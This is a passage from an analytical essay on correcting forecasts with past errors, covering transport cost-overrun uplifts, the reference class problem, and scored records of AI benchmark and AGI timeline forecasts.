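In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two colleagues reported that costs had exceeded estimates in about nine out of ten transport projects, and argued that deliberate underestimation was the best explanation. The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui disputed this in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018). They argued that an early budget is a poor baseline because the client is still working out what to build. Overruns are smaller when measured from the award of the construction contract. They also argued that an overrun does not show that anyone was biased or dishonest, since designs change and problems emerge during construction.

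Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied the same year in *Five Things You Should Know About Cost Overrun*. They defended measuring overruns against the estimate made at the decision to build, because decision-makers rely on that estimate when they commit to a project, and later estimates cannot have informed their choice. They accepted that scope changes and complexity raise costs, but traced the overruns to planners who repeatedly underestimate both.

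The typical overrun reported for a type of project can depend heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. For UK rail projects, De Reyck and colleagues found median overruns of 40% and 60% measured from estimates at the two earliest planning stages, and of 0%, 0% and −1% measured from estimates at the next three. The later estimates already included an average allowance for risk, so the planning stage is not the only reason for the drop.

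Either baseline works for setting an uplift, however, as long as planners apply the uplift to an estimate that matches the baseline's project stage and treatment of contingency. An overrun measured from contract award cannot correct a budget written three years earlier. Flyvbjerg's baseline is more useful to a government deciding whether to build, and Love's is more useful to a client who has already decided and wants to know what the contractor will end up charging.

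The disagreement about causes matters more, because it affects how long the bias will last. If promoters lower their estimates to win approval, the bias should continue for as long as low estimates help them win it. If most overruns come from changes of scope, a project with a fixed design needs a smaller uplift. De Reyck and colleagues agree that scope changes cause many of the large overruns but do not accept them as an excuse. They think budgets should allow for future changes unless the enlarged project has to go back to the first stage for approval.

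### Tests of accuracy

The Department for Transport's 2020 study counts two papers on UK offshore wind farms as evidence for basing uplifts on past projects, because projects were more likely to stay within a larger budget and a longer schedule. Any increase would have that effect, even one chosen at random. To show that the method improves accuracy, researchers have to test it out of sample.

Bayram and Al-Jibouri tested uplifts on 420 building projects in Turkey. They calculated the uplifts from three-quarters of the projects and used them to predict the costs of the rest. The uplifts improved the forecasts, and before the design stage they did better than the alternatives. Once a design existed, regression models that used details of the project were more accurate.

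Batselier and Vanhoucke compared forecasting methods on 56 construction projects and found that reference class forecasting beat both a simulation of project risks and a standard method of extrapolating from progress so far. They tried four reference classes, from a broad sector down to a single company, and the narrowest gave the most accurate cost forecasts. Other studies in the department's review found that combining the outside view with a detailed estimate of the project worked better than either alone, which fits Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure. However, one of these studies covered a single bridge and another covered only eight car plants.

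A result on political forecasting may be the most relevant to AGI forecasts. Chang and colleagues found that people trained in probabilistic reasoning forecast more accurately than people who weren't, and that learning to use comparison classes and base rates contributed most to the improvement. These forecasters had no project to promote, so the method seems to reduce errors beyond those caused by self-interested optimism.

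There is less evidence on how well the official UK uplifts have worked. According to the Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note*, rail cost estimates that included the uplifts and contingencies then in use rose by only 7% on average as projects moved through the planning stages. That suggests little remaining bias, but an average doesn't show whether budgets overran as often as predicted. If planners had set 100 budgets to leave a 20% chance of overrun, about 20 should have overrun. De Reyck and colleagues asked for this kind of comparison, using predictions and final costs since 2004. In the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), the panel also called for more formal evaluation of finished projects, and found that costs still received relatively little attention in appraisals.

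### What planners do when they expect an uplift

A promoter who knows that the department will add 57% can submit a lower estimate. To keep the final figure at £300 million, they would submit £191 million. Past errors would then understate the new ones, because planners made the earlier estimates without expecting a correction.

A generous budget can also raise the actual cost. Flyvbjerg warns that people may control costs less tightly if they think they can spend the whole uplift. Suppose the metro would have cost £357 million under a tight budget, but its managers receive £480 million and spend it all. The project then enters the database as a 60% overrun on the £300 million estimate and helps to justify a high uplift for the next metro.

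Governments can reduce this problem by holding the extra money outside the project's budget. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the organisation responsible for a project uses the contingency figure to plan its reserves, but typically does not give the money to the project itself. Flyvbjerg also recommended independent appraisal and making local authorities pay part of any overrun. Central reserves can, however, lead planners to ask for excessive contingencies. A 2013 study of major infrastructure projects, listed in the Department for Transport's guidance, found that planners did this when they had difficulty getting funds released.

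### Which class a technology date belongs to

A guided bus runs along a fixed path, either on rubber wheels or on tracks. Flyvbjerg had too few examples to make guided buses a separate class, so he grouped those on wheels with roads and those on tracks with rail. For a £100 million scheme with a 20% chance of overrun, the budget is £132 million if the scheme is classed as a road and £157 million if it is classed as rail.

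Any case belongs to many classes at once, and their records can lead to different estimates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Flyvbjerg's rule is similar in that a class should be broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough for its members to be comparable.

A little algebra shows what is at stake. Suppose a planner has n projects just like the new one and N from a broader class whose true average overrun differs by d. If individual overruns are independent and have standard deviation σ in both classes, the expected squared error in estimating the average is σ²/n from the narrow class and d² + σ²/N from the broad one. The narrow class is better only if

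d > σ × √(1/n − 1/N)

With 5 close matches, 100 looser ones and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the planner should prefer the close matches only if the two groups' true averages differ by more than 13 points. The planner usually does not know this difference, and a statistical test on a few projects can easily miss it. Flyvbjerg found no significant difference between UK rail projects and those elsewhere, but he had only three from the UK.

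The choice of reference class mostly affects the size of the uplift for construction projects, but for a technology date it can reverse the direction. Suppose an AI company promises AGI in four years. If the promise belongs with rail projects, whose median delay in the 2020 study was 20%, the corrected median is 4.8 years, with a 20% chance that it takes more than 6.4. Among 1,318 IT projects from around the world, the median delay was zero, so the median stays at four years, with a 20% chance of more than 6.3. The 36 British IT projects give a median of 6.0 years and a 20% chance of more than 9.6. None of these classes makes the median earlier.

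Past predictions about other people's progress can imply an earlier date. METR's 2025 trend line was one such prediction, and 12-hour tasks arrived about 15 months ahead of it. If the actual wait in comparable cases was typically three-quarters of the forecast wait (a waiting-time ratio of 0.75), a four-year forecast would become three years. Selecting only predictions that came true early would guarantee a ratio below 1, just as selecting only late projects would guarantee a delay.

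The two classes also involve different events. A delivery delay concerns one organisation's plan, but AGI arrives when the first developer succeeds, so it could arrive on time even if most companies were late. If five companies each had a 20% chance of keeping a four-year promise, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded in time would be 67%. But companies that depend on the same chips and ideas are far from independent. If they all succeeded or failed together, the probability would still be 20%.

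The transport classes also contain only finished projects, so they leave out abandoned ones, which would correspond to the 40% of curriculum teams that never finished. Applying an uplift from such a class means assuming that the project will eventually be completed. Someone who has to prepare for early AGI needs the lower end of the interval, which an uplift for overruns does not provide.

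## The record of errors in AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress predict either what score AI will reach on a test by a set date or when AI will first do a particular thing. Score forecasts give a cleaner record of errors, because each one can be checked on its date whether progress has been fast or slow. Date forecasts are closer to what an AGI forecaster needs, but many of them are still unresolved.

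### Scores forecast for a set date

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, to forecast AI performance on four benchmarks. Two of them were MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) compares the first forecasts, which were for June 2022, with the results. The best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to rise to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a test of images altered to fool AI.

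The MATH result came out on the day of the forecast's deadline, so the crowd's forecast would have looked much more accurate if the deadline had been one day earlier. But other forecasters had also expected slow progress. Steinhardt had thought the crowd's MATH forecasts were too high, and paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a separate forecast of the score in 2026. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3% by then.

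In July 2022 Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH but again far too low on MMLU.

A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began the same summer. It had 169 participants, some of them experts in a relevant field and others superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of forecasting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI outcomes.

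| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture than occurred. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

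People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Around the turn of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, forecasting where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. According to a review by the research group Epoch AI, their median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems (1.1 against an actual 1.13). The table shows the survey's other four benchmarks below the two best-known ones from the 2021 contest. A positive error means more progress than forecast.

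| Benchmark | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) | Error (points) | Error (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 | +1.9 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1 | 68 | +11 | +0.5 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62 | 82 | +20 | +1.0 |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60 | 72.6 | +12.6 | +0.6 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40 | 40.7 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88 | 80.9 | −7.1 | −0.5 |

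The last column gives each miss in log-odds, because a point is harder to gain near the ends of the scale. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and they rise linearly with capability if scores follow the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted. In log-odds, the 7-point miss on SWE-bench is about as large as the 13-point miss on OSWorld. The conversion is rough, because some benchmarks have steeper curves than others.

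The respondents' forecasts of real-world effects were too low in one case and too high in another. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Other panels also underestimated AI progress over roughly the same period. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose second round drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored its forecasts and others. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated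 it by less.

Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, and models reached 53% a year before that date. Most panelists expected models to have an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April.

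The AI Digest's respondents forecast FrontierMath about eight months before Todd did, with less information, and were almost exactly right. Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too low. It was not yet clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's numbers were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although on a steady trend a score that doubles from 2% to 4% later doubles from 10% to 20%, rather than rising two points to 12%. Someone using the errors from the AI Digest survey would barely correct a FrontierMath forecast, while someone using those from LEAP would raise it a great deal.

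### Dates forecast too early and too late

The most famous wrong dates for AGI were too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years away, and the older of these have failed.

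Forecasts of narrower milestones have a more even record. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 of them, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Alexander checked the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found no overall bias. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast, and six had arrived later or were overdue. The experts expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which was right to the year. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, though, AI progressed more slowly than the experts expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming.

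Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, mostly with different experts. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the new forecasts and none arrived late. Three of the nine had arrived before the survey began. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the experts' median forecast was 2027. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey, reached five more milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

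Alexander suspects that many experts give a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. The 2016 forecast that AI would be able to write a history essay in seven years happened to be right. In 2022 the experts' median forecast was three years, but the actual wait was a few months.

Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a review of 64 AI questions that had resolved by mid-2021. The review found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus forecasters had expected progress too soon.

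People who make bold public predictions have often been too early. The annual State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and attributes the misses more to timing than to direction. In 2023, it predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this happened later. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. The same review covers Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

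Todd found AI company leaders slightly too optimistic. In Todd's judgment, it would have worked fairly well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This is a rule of thumb rather than a count of promises, but it suggests that the leaders erred in the opposite direction from nearly everyone else.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. It describes how AI could automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027, with dated predictions along the way. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. Six months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at 70–90%.

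Part of the rise may come from a change in which predictions the AI Futures Project graded. Its second estimate left out the predictions for mid-2025 benchmark scores, including a predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified, where the best model reached 74.5%. The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. In the first review, averaging by category gave 58–66% of the predicted pace, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, because nearly half of them were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Revenue stayed ahead of the scenario throughout. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, against the scenario's $38 billion for the leading company.

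*AI 2027* should also count for less than a median forecast. It described what was meant as the most likely course of events, and its forecasters' median dates were later. If delay is more likely than early arrival, events should usually run behind such a scenario even when the forecasters' probabilities are right.

### How often the intervals held the outcome

A biased median does less harm if the forecaster's interval is wide enough to include the outcome. Few AI forecasters have published intervals that anyone has scored, and the results vary widely.

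In the 2021 contest, the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far upper tails of the crowd's distributions, partly because Hypermind's software capped how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, commented that without the cap the MMLU result might have fallen inside a 90% interval (a 40% chance, in Lifland's case), but the MATH result very probably would not have. The other two results were towards the tails but not far out. A year later, one of Hypermind's two results was again far outside the forecast range.

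The 2016 experts did much better. By 2023 only one milestone had fallen outside their 90% interval, because AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*. Of the nine milestones in the 2022 survey that arrived early, eight came before the date by which the experts gave them a 10% chance. If those 10% dates had been right, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have arrived before them, but eight did so within a year.

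The tournament probabilities also allow a rough check. A central 80% interval leaves 10% of the probability on each side. If the percentages are the chances that AI would do at least as well as it did, three of the four outcomes were above the superforecasters' 80% interval, but only one was above the experts'. Todd's five formal forecasts for LEAP included intervals. Three of the intervals contained the outcome or seemed on course to, and the other two forecasts were far too slow.

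A group of forecasters' intervals can also be shown to be too narrow before anyone knows the answer. In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini noted that many people hold very confident opinions about the future of AI, and invited readers to answer a list of questions about it, giving 90% intervals for the numerical ones (Carlini 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*). On the example question, readers' intervals were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them. At least half of the readers were therefore certain to miss, although 90% intervals should miss only about a tenth of the time.

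### Waiting-time ratios

A forecaster can compare errors over six months with errors over thirty years by dividing the actual wait by the forecast wait. The table gives this ratio for forecasts whose dates are clear enough to calculate it.

| Forecast | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work | 20 years | over 61 years | above 3 |
| Company leaders' promises, by Todd's rule | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 3 |
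| *AI 2027*, at 70–90% of its pace | 10 months | 11 to 14 months | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Hypermind crowd, 2021: 50% on MATH | 46 months | 10 months | 0.2 |
| Todd, August 2025: 94% on FrontierMath | 5 years | 13 months | 0.2 |
| LEAP experts, 2025: AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | 12 years | 1 year | 0.08 |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem of that difficulty | 29 years | 21 months | 0.06 |
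| AI researchers, 2022: five milestones that ChatGPT reached | 4 to 10 years | 3 months | 0.03 to 0.06 |

Several of the forecast waits need interpretation. Todd forecast 97% on FrontierMath for 2030, and a straight line to that point from the 32% forecast for the end of 2026 passes 94% late in 2030. Todd reports that the median date in the December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers was about 2054. According to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, the LEAP experts gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, which puts their median around 2037.

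The table is not a fair sample of AI forecasts, and its rows are not independent, so the median of the last column is not a reliable multiplier for an AGI forecast. The median of the eight ratios is 0.2, which would shorten a ten-year wait to two years.

### Forecasts that are still open

Suppose someone forecasts that each of ten events will take ten years, and they take 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 17 and 25 years. The forecasts are unbiased, since half the events come early and half late. But a reviewer who scores them after eight years sees only the first four events, whose actual waits were 0.4 to 0.8 times the forecast, and concludes that the forecasts were much too long. The other six forecasts are still open, and five of those events will come late.

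Statisticians call this censoring. The reviewer knows that each open wait will be longer than the time elapsed so far, but not how much longer. Leaving out the open forecasts makes early arrivals too large a share of the record. This affects all the ratios of 0.2 or below in the table, because each could be calculated only because AI did something years ahead of schedule. In the 2022 expert survey, for example, no median date was earlier than 2024, so when Alexander checked it in 2023, a milestone could be early or open but not yet late.

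Censoring can also hide forecasts that are turning out too early. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt this forecast, but nobody can score it until the date has passed.

Survival analysis makes use of open cases, such as patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. Its best-known tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, can be applied to the 2016 survey. Alexander graded 11 of the 32 milestones as reached by 2023. If waits are counted in years from 2016, the median ratio of actual to forecast wait for those 11 is 0.6, which suggests that AI took little more than half the time the experts expected.

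The forecasts for the other 21 milestones are still open, but each sets a minimum for its ratio. After seven years, that minimum is 0.7 for a forecast of a ten-year wait and 1.75 for a forecast of a four-year wait. The estimate is built from the ratios at which milestones arrived, taken from lowest to highest. Each step uses the share of forecasts that ended at that ratio, out of all those that had stayed open long enough to reach it.

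| Ratio | Forecasts that reached this ratio | Milestones that arrived at it | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 2 | 93% |
| 0.6 | 26 | 4 | 79% |
| 1.0 | 11 | 2 | 64% |
| 1.1 | 8 | 1 | 56% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 2 | 38% |

In the second row, 4 of 26 forecasts ended, so the share still open fell from 93% to 93% × 22/26, or 79%. The share drops below half at a ratio of 1.2, the estimated median. Counting the open forecasts therefore doubles the median ratio and reverses the apparent bias, with experts' predictions slightly too early instead of too late.

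This correction is weak because it assumes that forecasts that drop out at a low ratio would have turned out like the rest, yet those with the longest predicted waits always drop out first. One of these was a forecast of when AI would prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. The experts' median date was 2066, so it dropped out after seven years at a ratio of only 0.14. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, which puts the final ratio at 0.2 or less. If forecasts of distant events tend to have lower ratios than forecasts of near ones, the estimate of 1.2 is too high for distant events.

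Forecasts of scores on a set date avoid most of the problem, provided that the reviewer waits for the date. The AI Digest survey covered five benchmarks, all with forecasts for the end of 2025, and the results for all five are known, with two clear underestimates, one overestimate and two near hits. Todd's review in October 2026 included forecasts for the end of that year. It was possible by then to tell that progress was ahead of those forecasts, but too early to tell that it had fallen short. Sarma and colleagues recommend regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with accuracy tracked for each type of forecaster. These would quickly build a record with few unresolved forecasts, but it would include no data on errors at the longer lead times that matter for most AGI forecasts.

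Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be too low by at most 12 points. Once AI nears the top of a benchmark, the errors no longer show how far it is ahead of the forecast. The questions also aren't a random sample of AI progress, since their writers tend to pick tests that AI has not yet passed and on which they expect scores to change.

### One surprise, many errors

Two rows in the table of ratios record the same event, the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Another row contains five milestones that a single product reached. Counting these as seven errors would greatly overstate the evidence.

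If n errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

A set of n errors with pairwise correlation ρ gives only as much precision as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. At a correlation of 0.5, 20 errors are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and 100 errors to 2.0. Adding more questions cannot raise this number above 1/ρ. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI forecasts, but it was very high among the economic forecasters Reifschneider and Tulip studied.

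Reasoning models are an example of how such correlation arises. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the AI Digest's survey was under way. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%, and the best on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 71.7%. People who had answered before the announcement were using outdated scores for both benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four broad measures of capability improved faster than a single straight line from 2023 would predict. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted those three measures best, and the reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

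Anyone who expected the older trend to continue therefore underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and METR's time horizons all at once. Ho and colleagues' one-year test missed for the same reason. The underestimates from the 2021 contest, the 2022 tournament and the second expert survey also overlap heavily, because the contest and the tournament both used MATH and MMLU, and all three sets of forecasts predate most of the rapid improvement in language models that began in 2022.

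Most of the large underestimates come from two causes, that improvement and the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The mathematical results of 2026 could be a third surprise or a continuation of the second. Even three independent surprises could easily all be in the same direction by chance.

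## Whether errors on past AI questions carry over to AGI

Most of the scored forecasts concern benchmarks, revenue or mathematics, at lead times of a few months to about four years. Using their errors to correct an AGI date assumes that errors about AGI will be similar, although AGI is a vaguer target and may be much further away. The correction works only if forecasters keep making the same mistakes, the units stay comparable from one test to the next, AGI is about as predictable as a benchmark score, and errors can be scaled up to longer lead times.

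### Tests that change scale

Developers replace benchmarks when models outgrow them, and a forecast error on the old test may not be the same size on the new one. Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audits public evidence on 62 AI systems, seven of which had time horizons on both METR's original tasks and the enlarged set of January 2026. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. An error of two doublings on the old tasks would therefore be about 2.4 doublings on the new ones.

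Whether errors carry over can also depend on the unit used to measure them. Six models had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gap between two models was about the same size on both tests in log-odds, but about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro in percentage points. With only six models, Costa could reliably detect only changes in gap size of at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% change would take 23 to 31 models.

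Converting errors to years removes part of this problem. If a new test stretches the scale by a factor of 1.2, an error of two doublings becomes 2.4, but a rate of two doublings a year also becomes 2.4, so the error is still one year. Waiting-time ratios have the same advantage. The conversion fails if the forecast and the outcome come from different versions of a test. For example, METR's 2025 trend line used the old tasks, while the measurement that put progress 15 months ahead of it used the new ones.

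METR's time horizons supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so a flaw in METR's method would affect most of them. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of training compute, too few to reliably forecast capability from compute. Costa selected the systems rather than attempting a full census, so these shares may not hold for all AI systems.

### A vaguer and more distant target

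Good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not extend to AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could be good at predicting whether a model will exceed 90% on MMLU by a certain year, but bad at predicting when AI will match human intelligence in general. They add that AI researchers lack training in forecasting, superforecasters lack expertise in AI, and nobody has evidence about which kind of expertise matters more for predicting AGI. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection of 95 old predictions, the experts' forecasts closely resembled those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

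*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that a language model's high score on existing sets of forecasting questions reflects a general ability to forecast. Question writers favour topics that interest competitive forecasters, and testers need questions that resolve quickly. Past forecasting questions about AI progress were selected in the same ways.

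In that record, errors change from one question to the next even when the forecasters and the lead time stay the same. The AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about one mathematics benchmark, too low on cybersecurity and too high on software repairs. An average of such errors is a poor guide to the error on a single new question such as AGI.

AGI also differs from a benchmark because it requires AI to do essentially all intellectual work, so it arrives only when the last necessary ability does. Suppose AGI needs five abilities, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. If they are independent, the chance of having all five by then is 3%. For that chance to be 50%, each ability would need an 87% chance. A forecaster whose benchmark forecasts are unbiased could therefore still expect AGI too early if they treat it like a typical benchmark. The effect is smaller if the abilities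 tend to arrive together, which is plausible because each new general-purpose model improves at many tasks at once. But as Sarma and colleagues note, a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on the other 20%.

AGI forecasts can also influence the outcome more than benchmark forecasts do. Forecasts of early dates attract money and talent, and can prompt regulation. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chipmakers adopted that rate as a target. A deliberate slowdown could delay AGI by years without affecting a benchmark score due in six months.

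Lead time is less of an obstacle for people who expect AGI soon. A forecaster with a median of 2029 can use the three-year errors in the record. A forecaster with a median of 2047 has to scale those errors up to a lead time of about 20 years. That multiplies them by 2.6 if errors grow with the square root of lead time, or by 6.7 if they grow in proportion to it. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives 4.4 for a forecaster with six years of data. Even the forecaster with the 2029 median has to scale up the errors for the late end of the interval, which may extend into the 2040s.

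### The alternative to using the record

A forecaster who rejects errors on past AI questions as irrelevant still has to choose an interval width, and would usually base it on their stated confidence. Stated confidence has a poor record too, both on general-knowledge questions and in economic forecasts more than a year ahead. It would be surprising if it were more reliable for AGI, a question that is vaguer, further away and impossible to practise on.

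The forecaster can also assume only that they are as overconfident about AGI as about benchmarks. This is weaker than assuming that the errors will be the same size, and it doesn't require converting points on a test into years until AGI. Suppose the forecaster's 80% intervals on benchmark questions contained 60% of outcomes. If their errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals should have been about 1.5 times as wide, because an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way and a 60% interval only 0.84. The forecaster would then make their AGI interval 1.5 times as wide.

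This is a reason to widen the intervals of people with a record of overconfidence, but not everyone's. The AI experts surveyed in 2016 gave 90% intervals that had missed only one milestone by 2023. Multiplying their AGI intervals by a factor based on a more confident group's errors would make them too wide. Past errors are also a weaker reason to shift AGI intervals earlier or later than to widen them, because overconfidence is common across many subjects, while the direction of errors has depended on the subject and the period, as it did with US energy forecasts.

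### Correcting the same bias twice

Forecasters read about their own mistakes, so they may already have corrected for them in a new forecast. For example, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of model performance, rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. Extending that pace would have given a forecast of 133.4 for August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 that month, 16.6 points above that forecast.

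Suppose the forecaster then switched to the pace of the best reasoning models since September 2024, about 14.8 points a year. The forecast for June 2026 would have been 162.4, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Adding the old error as well, scaled down for the shorter lead time, would have made the forecast about 12 points too high, or roughly ten months of progress at the new pace. The match to within 0.1 points is partly luck, and Epoch AI has estimated these scores with data that nobody had at the time. Still, the example shows that a correction one forecast badly needed can make the next one less accurate.

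If a forecaster has already adjusted a predicted waiting time for past errors, correcting it again compounds the adjustment. Suppose events used to take 0.6 times as long as forecast, and a forecaster has learned to say six years instead of ten. Multiplying by 0.6 again gives 3.6 years. A user can avoid this by asking how the forecaster made the new forecast and counting only errors made with the same method. For AI, this excludes much of the record, because many forecasters changed their methods after ChatGPT and again after the first reasoning models.

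Some forecasters may have only partly corrected for past errors. In 2025, Todd set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and these turned out too low. How much more to correct therefore depends on whether the faster pace lasts or increases further.

### Has progress changed speed?

If progress sped up only once, in 2024, the large underestimates before then came from a break in the trend, and forecasts that use the new speed should have little bias. If progress is still speeding up, straight-line forecasts will continue to be too low.

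The evidence for a change in 2024 is strong, at least for programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without that ability. Epoch AI also dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. The finding may not extend to all intellectual work, because computers can check answers in programming and mathematics automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. Progress sped up on all but one of the four measures Epoch AI compared. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, although its data cover only about a year before reasoning models.

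The most detailed evidence of a further speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

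The estimate depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. The table shows how each figure would change a forecast that AI will reach some level in four years at the old speed.

| Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Wait |
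|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3.6 years |
| 1.4 times | 2.9 years |
| 1.9 times | 2.1 years |
| 2.9 times | 1.4 years |

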